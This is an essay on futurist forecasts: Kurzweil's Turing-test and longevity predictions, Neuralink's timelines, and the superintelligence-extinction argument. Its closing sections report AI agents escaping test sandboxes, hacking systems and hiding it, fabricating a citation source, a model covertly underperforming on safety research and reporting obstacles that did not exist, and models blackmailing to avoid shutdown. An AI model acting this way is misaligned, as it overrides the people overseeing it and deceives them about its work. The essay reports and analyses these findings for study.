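Kurzweil has kept the date 2029 but changed what he predicts for it. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by then. In 2005 he wrote that passing it by the end of the 2020s would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". In his 2024 book he repeats the test but expects the machine to have abilities far beyond those of the best humans in most fields. It will have to hide them to pass, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. *Machines of Loving Grace* attributes an even broader prediction to him, that an AI will match people at every task by 2029, and an AI could fall far short of that while still passing a conversation test.

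For years most experts thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 was far too early. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence in about 2060. In 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers told IEEE Spectrum's readers that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such a machine. The consensus forecast on Metaculus was in the 2040s or 2050s until a series of surprising advances brought it to 2029 in May 2022.

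The only version with complete rules for deciding whether it came true is his $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours on each candidate. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

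These conditions are hard to meet. Even a perfect imitator could fail by chance, because judges who could not tell it from a person would in effect rank it at random. A session consists of at least three trials, and the published rules leave open how many the computer has to pass. A committee of three will settle the details, with one member for each side and a third whom both accept. The bet was still undecided by December 2026. Forecasters on the Metaculus page that Barnett (2020) opened, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance that a computer will pass at 85%.

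### Turing tests since 2014

In Turing's original 1950 game, a man pretended to be a woman while an interrogator tried to find him out. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about progress, not the standard for passing.

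People have often confused Turing's forecast with Kurzweil's bet against Kapor. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling judges 33% of the time in five-minute conversations, and The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil the money. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was, rather than claim victory, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. If the Reading result counts, Turing's forecast came true 14 years late.

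Large language models have done far better. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players paired with a model identified it correctly only 60% of the time.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a controlled test closer to Turing's. Each judge talked with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. A machine that judges could not distinguish from a person would therefore win half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, won 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, won 56%. GPT-4o, a baseline, won 21%, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot.

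Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently helped the 284 participants, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses their conversations. This weakens the objection that the judges may have known too little about AI to ask good questions.

The length of the conversation may matter more. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025), participants could talk for as long as they liked, and only one mistook the machine for a person. The machine was GPT-4, an older model, so the lack of a time limit may not fully explain the result. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a machine that passes a five-minute test would pass Kapor's two-hour one.

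A more recent test was held in Finnish, because the researchers expected the language and culture to give the model trouble. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games, in which judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the standard for passing that the researchers had set in advance. But the sample is small, and judges whose true accuracy was 60% would still do this badly in about one in five tests of this size.

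Passing a short Turing test has turned out to mean less than Kurzweil expected. He treated passing the test as proof that a machine had mastered human-level language and common sense. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version, but GPT-5, released after that, still scored far below full marks on Hendrycks's scale of human mental abilities. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

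Kurzweil now talks more about AGI than about the test. 이 (2026) reports in *美 미래학자 커즈와일 “인류 영생” 재차 주장* that he said at a San Francisco conference in April that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, though he admitted that its definition might be vague. He is writing a book called *AGI Has Arrived!*, to be published that year. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he went further, saying that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done".

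Kurzweil's prediction about conversation by text is close to coming true three years early, and would already have come true under easier rules than the ones he accepted. His claim that AI will do everything a person can do has not come true, but it has three years left. The critics who thought the date absurd were wrong in either case, because a forecast that looked decades too early in 2018 is now close to the consensus.

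### Was he right for the reason he gave?

Ray Kurzweil's predictions about computer hardware were largely correct. In a 1991 interview, which TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* (2026) revisits, he argued that falling prices for computing would make it practical for machines to handle speech, pictures and other kinds of information.

The history of neural networks supports Kurzweil. In 1964 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed him a network with one layer of artificial neurons that could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought more layers would solve the problem. He died in 1971 without testing the idea, and for decades networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than anyone could afford. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a dollar buys increased about 2.8-billion-fold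 between 1969 and 2016. Companies also helped by spending far more and finding more efficient algorithms, but the networks would have stayed impractical without cheaper computing.

He was mostly wrong about software. He told Kapor that reverse-engineering the brain would produce programs that think like people. Nobody has copied a human brain, and today's language models got their abilities from training on enormous amounts of text. Artificial neurons loosely imitate real ones, but Kurzweil wrote in his 2024 book that researchers devised the method before they understood in detail how biological networks are organised.

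Kurzweil made a better guess elsewhere in the 2001 essay. He suggested that people might train large neural networks to understand language, and that computers would be able to read on their own by the 2010s and could then read all the world's literature. This is quite close to how companies train language models, but he presented it as one possibility among several and called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario".

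Kurzweil made two large errors that partly cancelled out. Computing became cheaper more slowly than his curve predicted, but this mattered little because AI companies train their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, not on $1,000 machines. The software also turned out not to need the brain scans he thought it would.

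## Predictions of human augmentation and the end of ageing

Kurzweil expects computers to move into the body as they shrink. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, Kurzweil (2024) predicts that microscopic machines called medical nanorobots will travel in the blood in the 2030s, destroy germs and adjust levels of hormones, oxygen and nutrients. He thinks people will largely be able to overcome disease and ageing by the end of that decade. He also expects other nanorobots to link the brain to computers in the cloud. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed in the collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that people would not know whether an answer had come from their neurons or from the AI.

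He expects an earlier milestone called longevity escape velocity, the point at which each year of medical progress adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy. In Barcelona he predicted it would come around 2032. He does not promise immortality, because people could still die in accidents.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari is more concerned that a small, rich elite will upgrade itself and leave everyone else behind. In *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, he argues that humanity has brought famine, plague and war largely under control and will next pursue immortality, happiness and godlike powers. He offers the book as a way to discuss present choices and gives few checkable dates. He also thinks hopes like Kurzweil's are premature, because modern medicine has saved people from early death without lengthening the natural human lifespan.

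Elon Musk founded the company Neuralink in 2016 to build brain-computer interfaces. He complained to the blogger Tim Urban that speech and typing force the brain to compress its concepts into an "incredibly low data rate". He said that two people with implants could exchange concepts directly. Fortune (2017) reported his estimate that people with no disability could use the technology in about eight to ten years, depending heavily on regulators and on how well it worked for disabled people.

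### How the dates have moved

| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2016: longevity escape velocity | About 2029 | He now says 2032 |
| Musk, 2017: implants usable by people with no disability | 2025 to 2027 | Trials only, in people with serious conditions |
| Musk, 2019: approval for human trials | End of 2020 | First implant in January 2024 |
| Musk, 2024: about 1,000 people with implants | 2026 | More than 30 |
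| Musk, 2025: first implant to restore sight | End of 2025 | None reported by November 2026 |

Over ten years, Kurzweil has pushed back his predicted date for longevity escape velocity by three years, so the date is still getting closer. His account of how people will reach it has changed more. In 2016, as 이 recalls, he expected this to happen through nanorobots that would replace the immune system. In his 2024 book, he predicts that the nanorobots will arrive after escape velocity, and that drugs discovered with AI will have to keep people alive until then.

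Musk's early dates for human trials had little basis. In July 2019 he said Neuralink was aiming for approval by the end of 2020, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk's missed deadlines for FDA approval of Neuralink brain-chip trials* (2023). Futurism lists his later promises: "less than a year" in 2020, "later this year" in February 2021 and "next year" about ten months later. But Neuralink did not apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until early 2022, according to current and former employees who spoke to reporters for an investigation carried by Gulf News. The FDA rejected the application and listed dozens of concerns, including the safety of the lithium battery.

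Musk's forecast of 1,000 patients was far too high. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* compares it with the 21 participants that Neuralink reported in January 2026. The article also cites his promise that Blindsight, an implant for blind people, would first be implanted in a human by the end of 2025. In December 2026 Musk again said that the first one was coming "soon", but he named no patient or date, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026).

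The forecast about healthy users has until April 2027 to come true and almost certainly won't. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* flatly rejected it at the time, and GeekWire's *Brain-computer interface* called Musk "characteristically overoptimistic"; both have been right so far.

### The arithmetic of longevity escape velocity

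Living for a year normally uses up a year of life expectancy. Kurzweil said in Barcelona that people who are diligent about their health now get back "as much as four months" of it through scientific progress, so they lose eight months. They would reach escape velocity when they get back all twelve.

For the gain to triple between 2025 and 2032, it must grow by 17% a year. In April 2026 Kurzweil again said that people were getting back four months a year and would get back twelve by 2032. With one year less, the required growth rises to 20%. The prediction appeals to older people because, on the 2025 path, someone with ten years left in 2025 would still have more than seven in 2032 and would never have fewer than that.

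The claim is easier to test in terms of death rates. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If medicine also reduces the risk at every age by a steady proportion, the risk $\mu$ at age $x$ in year $t$ is

$$\mu(x,t) = A\,e^{\,bx-\rho t}, \qquad b=\frac{\ln 2}{8}\approx 0.087$$

where $A$ sets the starting level and $\rho$ is the rate of medical progress. A person who lives one more year moves up the curve by $b$, while progress moves the curve down by $\rho$. Progress has therefore returned $\rho/b$ of a year. Returning four months requires death rates at every age to fall by about 3% a year. Returning twelve requires them to fall by about 8% a year, and to keep doing so.

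The actual decline has been much slower. According to the US National Center for Health Statistics, the age-adjusted American death rate fell by about 1% a year between 2000 and 2019. By the formula, that is a gain of about 1.4 months a year. Life expectancy at 65 rose at nearly the same rate, from 17.6 to 19.6 years over the period, or 1.3 months a year.

Life expectancy at birth has risen faster. Kurzweil's rough figures, 40 years in 1900 and nearly 80 now, imply a gain of almost four months a year. But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, which doesn't extend the life of someone who is already 60, and Kurzweil insisted in 2016 that he meant the years a living person has left. Even the gains at birth have slowed. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) found that life expectancy at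 birth in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of six and a half years between 1990 and 2019, or 2.7 months a year.

These figures are averages, whereas Kurzweil is talking about the most diligent people. Diligent people do live longer, but someone who gives up smoking gains those years only once. Escape velocity requires gaining at least another year of life expectancy every year, and Kurzweil gave no measurement in Barcelona showing that anyone gains even four months a year.

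### Why human trials take years

The most ambitious treatment now nearing human trials is partial cellular reprogramming. Four genes known as the Yamanaka factors can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Partial reprogramming uses them more sparingly, to make an old cell behave like a younger one while it remains, say, a nerve cell. The biologist David Sinclair has used the method to restore sight in mice with damaged optic nerves.

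The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* reports that Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, was due to lead the first human trials in 2026. Its treatment uses a virus to carry three of the four factors into the eyes of people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. It omits the fourth, c-Myc, which can cause cancer. Success would be a major advance against blindness, but the rest of the patient's body would go on ageing. NewLimit, another company, has a prototype drug that makes some human cells behave as they did when younger. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) found in July that most work of this kind had not gone beyond cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and often targeted a single disease.

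Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, shows how long the remaining steps take. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug and the protein it acts on, and had a candidate ready for testing in about 18 months. The first volunteers received it in November 2021. On 9 September 2026 Insilico gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if things go well, which would be eight or nine years after the first human dose. A treatment that began its first human trial in 2026 and moved at the same pace would reach patients in 2034 or 2035, after Kurzweil's deadline.

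Kurzweil answers that computers will replace most human trials. He writes that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce some key safety and efficacy data in hours. They could test a drug on far more simulated patients than any real trial could recruit, with every combination of age and illness. In an interview that The News International quotes, he said that trials with "simulated humans" will be happening by 2030, and that by 2032 computers will be able to go through all the possibilities. He concedes that a simulation might wrongly pass a dangerous drug and that officials will resist, but he expects the technology to be adopted anyway.

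His examples do not support such a short timetable. On Science Friday he cited AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins. Chemists can use a protein's shape to help design a drug, but they cannot predict from it what the drug will do to a 70-year-old with diabetes over ten years. In Barcelona he said that "we found the COVID vaccine in two days". Moderna did design its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but then tested it on some 30,000 volunteers, and the FDA authorised it in December. Even though the emergency sped up every stage, testing took more than a hundred times as long as design.

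Biologists have been making a similar complaint for twenty years. In *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (2005), Huber Warner and 27 other researchers on ageing objected that none of the therapies proposed by Aubrey de Grey, who popularised the idea of escape velocity, had been shown to extend the life of any organism. Experiments in mice have since provided better evidence, but they don't prove that a treatment will work in people. Before regulators can trust a simulator, someone has to compare its predictions with what happens to real patients, and for a drug meant to delay death, that means waiting to see when they die.

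AI could still shorten the process by discarding bad drug candidates early or by finding blood tests that predict a drug's long-term effects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to produce decades of medical progress in a few years. But this general acceleration would have to reach patients aged 60 and over within six years to meet Kurzweil's date.

### What brain implants can do

Neuralink's brain implant, the N1, has progressed faster than the search for a cure for ageing. A surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Software learns which patterns of brain activity go with which intended movements and converts the activity into computer commands.

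The number of Neuralink trial participants grew from three in early 2025 to 21 a year later. It had passed 30 by November 2026, according to *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026). That month the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, which could support an application to sell the device. The participants will have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Synchron, a competitor, inserts its device through a blood vessel. It got FDA approval for human trials in 2021, as Gizmodo notes, and implanted the device in ten people in its early American and Australian trials.

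The benefits are large for people who are paralysed. Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, had spent eight years tapping at a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh hoped to browse the web, send texts and play video games again. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that another participant has fed himself with a robotic arm and that some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

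A separate trial aims to restore speech. Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, attempts to say a sentence, and software converts the signals meant for his tongue and larynx into words. A computer speaks them in a copy of the voice he had before his illness. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports a speed of 75 words a minute for a prototype, about half that of ordinary conversation. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) says a Stanford team had already reached 62 words a minute in 2023, and describes Neuralink's contribution as making the equipment compact and wireless.

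Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, which combines the speed and accuracy of choosing targets. Picking the right square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The company's record, set in 2026, is 11.32 bits per second, slightly more than one such choice every second. Neuralink says an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, so their records are hard to compare.

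Rates have risen steadily but slowly. The best volunteer in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. If the two tests are roughly comparable, the record has tripled in nine years, and at that pace another tenfold gain would take more than eighteen years. Musk said in 2024 that Neuralink would start beating the record "by orders of magnitude" in the coming years. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics advertises over 200 bits per second for a rival implant, but that figure comes from the company's own benchmark, which does not show that a person can communicate at that rate.

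The most serious known complication affected Arbaugh. Within weeks of his operation, several threads had pulled out of his brain, leaving 10 to 15% of the electrodes working. Engineers restored his control by rewriting the software. In the second patient, 39% of the electrodes worked. Neuralink says the signal was better in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh, and that the device has caused no serious adverse events. Signals also drift, so participants had to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating the software. Training the software on 50,000 hours of recordings has cut this to about ten minutes for some of them.

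### Restoring a function and enhancing a healthy person

The bit rate that transforms Arbaugh's life would give most healthy people almost nothing, because they can already use a hand and a mouse. They would be accepting brain surgery for a gain of one or two bits per second. An implant for healthy users has to outperform the body by a wide margin, so Musk's forecast of October 2026 matters. He wrote that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

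Better decoding alone is unlikely to let people send each other uncompressed concepts. The implant reads the brain's instructions to muscles, so a person who uses it to speak has already compressed the thought into words, which is the step Musk wanted to avoid. Neuralink has started to experiment with other designs, such as a cursor that jumps straight to the user's intended target. But choosing a target faster is still far from sending someone a concept, and nobody has shown how to find an uncompressed concept in the brain's activity.

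Kurzweil's link to the cloud also requires sending information into the brain. The N1 only records from it. Neuralink's engineers have built a way for a participant to summon Musk's AI, Grok, without hands or voice, but the participant still has to read or hear the reply. Blindsight would send information in by stimulating the visual cortex with patterns from a camera. Musk compares its first images to Atari graphics and says later versions could surpass natural sight by showing infrared or radar. So far the only published results come from monkeys.

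Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes. Kurzweil estimates that the brain has 100 billion neurons, or about 100 million for each electrode. He predicts that nanorobots will close that gap without surgery by the mid-to-late 2030s. Nobody has put such a machine into a human brain, where it would have to reach the right places, draw power and send signals out through the skull without heating the tissue.

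Current non-surgical methods are much cruder. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* describes a system that reconstructs typed sentences from magnetic fields outside the skull. It got 39% of words wrong on average across nine healthy volunteers, and 22% for the best of them. The volunteers were typing on a keyboard throughout, which worked better for them than the system did.

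Harari argues that treatments for the sick lead to upgrades for the healthy. Plastic surgery, for example, began with soldiers wounded in the First World War and became a cosmetic industry. Brain implants may develop the same way, but in 2026 they are still at the treatment stage, and the first recipients do not resemble the elite he expects to be upgraded. Neuralink selects them for their disabilities, and Arbaugh's family was not well off.

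Kurzweil answers fears of inequality by comparing augmentation to mobile phones, which also began as expensive, unreliable toys for the rich and now number in the billions. Phones became cheap because chips did, but an implant also needs an operating theatre and years of medical follow-up, whose costs do not fall at the same rate. Musk, however, promised at the end of 2025 that surgery would be almost entirely automated within a year. Harari's objection would remain even if the price fell. Medicine for the sick aims to restore normal health, so poorer patients can catch up, but enhancement has no such end point, so people who can afford the newest version can stay ahead.

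## Books that predict human extinction from superintelligence

Kurzweil expects people to keep pace with machines by merging with them, but two well-known books describe machines that get rid of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky started out trying to build AGI and changed course when he realised how hard it might be to control.

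Bostrom was more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain of catastrophe. He called existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably bad, a plausible default outcome, and spent much of his book on ways to avoid it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

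### The argument in five premises

Both books rely on roughly the same argument:

1. People can build superintelligence. No law of physics holds machines to the human level, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days.
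2. Ability does not bring good aims with it. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A system could understand human ethics perfectly and still not act on it.
3. Most aims reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An AI with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if it has more power and if nobody switches it off or changes the goal. It needs no survival instinct for this.
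4. Training does not reliably instil the aims that developers intend. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well, but they can't read off from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction and ended up with creatures that crave ice cream.
5. Nobody can correct a failure afterwards. Once an AI could defeat everyone, a safety method that fails will not get a second try.

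If all five hold, a superintelligence will probably have the wrong aims, take the resources people need to live, and win any fight over those resources.

The two books differ on how a machine could end up with the wrong aims. Bostrom worried that it would follow instructions too literally. Told to make people smile, for example, it might paralyse their faces into smiles. MIRI now thinks this is not the main danger, because developers are far from being able to give an AI any precise goal.

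Whether superintelligence is attainable, whether training works and whether people could correct a failure are empirical questions. The orthogonality thesis is mostly philosophical, since it concerns which minds are possible. The claim about resources and shutdown is an argument about any competent planner, but whether real AI systems behave like such planners is also an empirical question.

Doubts about the five premises add up, because the conclusion needs all of them. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 59% chance that all five were true. At 70% each, the chance would be 17%. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Reaching that figure by this argument alone would require an average of about 98% per premise. Other routes to extinction would raise the total, but the argument also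 leaves a gap between an AI takeover and human extinction. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, notes that safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence could and would take over the world, but disagree about whether everyone would die. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay that puts humanity's chance of survival at 10 to 40%, bases that chance on the possibility that an AI with alien aims would find some practical benefit in keeping people alive.

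### A claim that no date can refute

Because the claim is conditional, years in which nobody builds a superintelligence do not count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares also decline to say when somebody will build one. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they distinguish easy predictions from hard ones and count the date as hard. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years. In 2025, MIRI came closest to giving a date when it wrote that its researchers would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

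The thesis would be disproved if someone built a superintelligence by current methods and people survived. If everyone died, no one would be left to confirm it. A safe superintelligence built by new methods would not disprove it, because the thesis covers only techniques like today's.

A conditional warning can still be a good one. An engineer can warn that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry without saying when the lorry will come, but the engineer relies on a theory that people have tested on smaller loads. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparably tested theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the answer. They argue that a theory of how training shapes AI should predict something about today's systems, and that millions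 of people use these systems every day without finding them plotting to kill anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems in the book's online supplement, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour. These include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Barnett and his co-founders reply that all of this is recognisably human, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict alien motives. That is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but a superintelligence with ordinary human vices could also be very dangerous.

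MIRI's own text contains two testable predictions. MIRI expects AI systems to pursue goals more doggedly as they get better at long tasks, and to get better at deception as they become more capable.

### What AI systems did in 2026

Both predictions did fairly well. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done, as Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and broke into real computer systems. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* adds that Anthropic had deliberately turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards for those tests, and that faulty test environments contributed. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI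 model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that, when required to cite a web page for a list of large lakes, uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that.

These agents treated security and honesty as obstacles to their tasks, much as MIRI expected. However, people had assigned those tasks, and none of the accounts describes an agent seeking lasting power for a goal of its own.

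GPT-6 Astra is a better test of whether training gives a model the aims its developers intended. In August, OpenAI's researchers noticed that it kept getting stuck on safety research. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project on measuring sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety versions and 16% in the capability versions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Its predecessor showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards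 a model for good results, but OpenAI could not establish the cause.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects reactions to the finding in its title. Soares took the finding as a sign that OpenAI has no idea what is going on inside its models and should back off. OpenAI's researchers suggested that Astra was being too cautious. Many safety tasks, such as training a model to evade monitoring, look unsavoury, and Astra may have become reluctant to help with them without learning to refuse openly.

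Over-caution is the more likely explanation for the gap. When OpenAI excluded every attempt in which the model's written reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points. Telling the model to be careful widened the original gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that the written reasoning left out. Over-caution is very different from a desire for power, but it is still a disposition that nobody intended, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it in most cases.

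Anthropic had more encouraging results in training a model not to misbehave. In 2025 its researchers had shown that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train such behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of their tests. Training it on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas cut the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

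Training the model on conversations in which it advises a user facing a dilemma worked as well as the best of the other training sets, with one twenty-eighth as much text. This was surprising because the conversations hardly resembled the tests. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares write that you can't get the AI you want "just by training it to be nice and hoping", but something close to that worked here in a situation very different from the training.

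How far this extends is uncertain. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without improving behaviour on separate audits, so a good score can be misleading. The model may also have become better at recognising tests. Even after training on documents about Claude's intended character, models answered questions about Claude's beliefs differently from questions about their own. Kutasov and his colleagues write that aligning superintelligent AI, meaning getting it to pursue the intended aims, is still unsolved.

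In a related experiment, described in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then trained them to behave well. Two models with identical behavioural training ended up with different values, depending on the documents. This offers some support to both sides, because it gives developers another way to shape an AI's values but also shows that the same behavioural training is compatible with more than one set of values, as the pessimists have long said.

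These results count against the book's strong claim that there will be no simple, predictable relationship between what developers intend and what they get, but they support the weaker claim that training often has unforeseen side effects. Such side effects are tolerable if people can find and fix them, so the danger depends heavily on whether people could do that with a superintelligence.

### The reviewers' objections and the replies

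Several critics dispute the comparison with evolution. Barnett and his co-founders point out that natural selection can only change the genome, which contains little of the information in a brain, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree. Kraus adds that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it or tried out test cases. MIRI answers that deep learning, though less random than evolution, also finds simple solutions that work and builds on them, so it too tends to produce rough substitutes for the intended goal. The critics have the stronger argument, and the advice experiment supports them. However, the results of upbringing are predictable only on average, and a world with one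 superintelligence would depend on how a single case turned out.

The sharpest dispute is over whether engineers get only one try at making superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, and argue that engineers can test their methods only in the first. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees, and that Microsoft, for instance, is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, where people can observe problems and fix them, as they did with cars and planes.

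Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy. If you enslave young dragons, they will roast you as adults, however slowly they grow up. The critics reasonably object that nobody knows anything about raising dragons. A more serious reply is that an AI people can safely test is in a different situation from one that could overpower them, so relying on the earlier tests is like trusting a Mars probe because it worked on Earth. Kraus finds no explanation of why the two situations should be so sharply divided.

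Collier, who wrote the Asterisk review, makes a similar point in a response to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI systems outperform human experts but cannot take over alone. The outcome in that range depends on how people respond, and she prefers *AI 2027* because it shows humanity failing through its own mistakes.

How long AI stays in this range depends on how fast it improves. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that AI that improves itself would shorten the period, while shortages of computing power and training data would lengthen it. The incidents of 2026 give the critics some support, because people noticed them and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August. But OpenAI also wrote that the industry had not solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", which gives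 the pessimists some support.

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that people could use AI to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic reports that Claude, working alone, trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for faults such as deception and sycophancy. This is useful progress on faults that researchers can already measure, but it does not answer the objection about proposals that nobody knows how to grade. Astra's behaviour also shows that the AI doing the research may quietly do it badly.

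Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI would win. In the book's story, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over. Kraus argues that Sable might have struggled if AI companies and biology laboratories had tightened their security, and that other AI systems could monitor a system like Sable for signs of malice. He also finds it implausible that nobody in the story tests Sable properly or suspects an AI of causing the plague. Events in 2026 support him. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, and OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing automated ways to shut its models down, as Bensinger reports. The story probably overstates how inattentive people would be, and this matters because Sable's success depends on their inattention.

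### How opinion has moved

The argument has gained standing since 2014, though mostly in weaker forms. In a 2023 statement, many leading researchers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". MIRI notes that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Signing did not require accepting the book's thesis, since someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance could sincerely sign.

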